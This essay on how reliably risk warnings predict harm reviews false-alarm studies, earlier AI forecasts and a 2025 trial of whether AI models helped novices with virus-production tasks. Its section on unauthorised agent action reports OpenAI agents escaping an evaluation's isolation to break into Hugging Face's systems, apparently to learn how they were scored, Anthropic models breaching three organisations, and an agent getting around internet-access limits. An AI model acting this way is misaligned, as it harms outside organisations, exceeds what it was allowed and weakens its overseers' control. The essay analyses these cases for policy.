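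In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) examined 88 cases that people had described as false alarms. The only four they accepted as false alarms were saccharin, food irradiation, a US maize blight and the 1976 swine flu. In most of the others, the danger was real, scientists hadn't settled the matter, or governments had never regulated it.

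Acting on a false alarm can cause serious harm. In the swine flu case, the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against an epidemic that never came. The vaccine caused Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can paralyse or kill, in about one in 100,000 of them, or roughly 400 people. Stopping the programme couldn't undo the harm to them.

The 88 cases were alleged false alarms, not a sample of all regulations or warnings, so four out of 88 does not give a false-alarm rate of about 5%. The method also counts a case as a false alarm only if scientific evidence has cleared the suspected hazard, and few people pay for research to clear a product that is already off the market. Some of the unsettled cases may therefore be false alarms that nobody will ever confirm. Collections of missed hazards have the reverse problem. The European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons from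 Early Warnings* (2001) concentrates on cases such as asbestos, where governments acted late and the damage was severe. To estimate how often warnings are right, researchers would have to list warnings as people made them and follow up every one.

### What became of earlier AI projections

Nobody has followed up AI warnings in that way, but some are now old enough to check. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 paper by 26 researchers, looked about five years ahead and expected AI to make cyberattacks cheaper and more common. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model against about 30 organisations and broken into a few. The danger was real, but clear public evidence of an attack carried out largely by AI came about two years after the period the paper covered.

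Unauthorised action by AI agents has also been documented. In 2016 *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* warned that systems might exploit the measures people use to score them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated during an evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported that August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, and that they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation scored them. Later that month Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

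These incidents are strong evidence that agents can act well outside what their developers authorised. They are weaker evidence that people could permanently lose control of an AI system, because people discovered these breaches and could still act against the agents responsible.

The attack on Hugging Face ended on July 13, and OpenAI found on July 20 that its own agents had probably carried it out. The public learned of some of Anthropic's breaches more than three months after they happened. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks. According to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September after another agent got around limits on its internet access. The evidence did change what a developer was doing, but it came from harm to outsiders, and the developer chose how to respond.

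Other projections failed. In January 2024 the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report* ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years, partly because AI could produce them cheaply during a year of major elections. Kapoor and Narayanan later reviewed 78 election deepfakes from that year and found that half weren't meant to deceive anyone. They argued that people could have made much of the deceptive material cheaply without AI. They found little sign of the predicted disruption, though they could review only deepfakes that somebody had noticed. The projection was wrong about 2024, but better systems could still disrupt later elections.

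Projected benefits have also failed to arrive by their predicted dates. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later hospitals still train and employ radiologists, and a government that had taken his advice would have had too few doctors to read its scans.

### The trial of novices in a laboratory

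*The California Report* quotes OpenAI's April 2025 statement that its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats". The company's evidence came from its own evaluations of the models, not from watching novices work in a laboratory. That summer, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran a more direct test, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026).

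Researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, and gave them eight weeks to attempt tasks modelled on the steps of producing a virus. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet-only group (6.6%).

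The difference wasn't statistically significant. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the true effect could be anything from cutting novices' chances of success by about three-quarters to multiplying them by more than two and a half. The researchers would have needed about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6%.

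The same result looks much more reassuring in percentage points. The difference is roughly −1.4 points, give or take 7.5, so the trial would rule out the 20-point improvement used as the threshold in the earlier example of a trigger. If a legislature had instead set the threshold at a doubling of the success rate, the same trial would not rule it out. When very few people succeed without AI, even a large relative increase is a small number of points, but it could matter a great deal if many people try.

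Hong and colleagues also found signs of a modest benefit. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was significant among all participants. It also tended to get further through each task. In an unplanned analysis that pooled the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while people who had it became less convinced that it did.

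The trial counts against the claim that mid-2025 models could easily turn novices into capable virologists. One of OpenAI's models had outscored 94% of expert virologists on a written test, so the trial also shows that such tests can be a poor guide to laboratory work. But the trial ended in August 2025, and developers had released better models by the time its results appeared in February 2026. No comparable trial of 2026 models seems to have been published, so a regulator who waits for one will probably have to use results from last year's models to decide about next year's.

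Claims that AI will cause mass deaths or human extinction remain untested, and the incidents of 2026 fell far short of either. Regulators can expect more evidence about particular steps that could lead to these outcomes, such as agents going beyond their instructions, but they can't count on getting evidence about the outcomes themselves early enough to use it.
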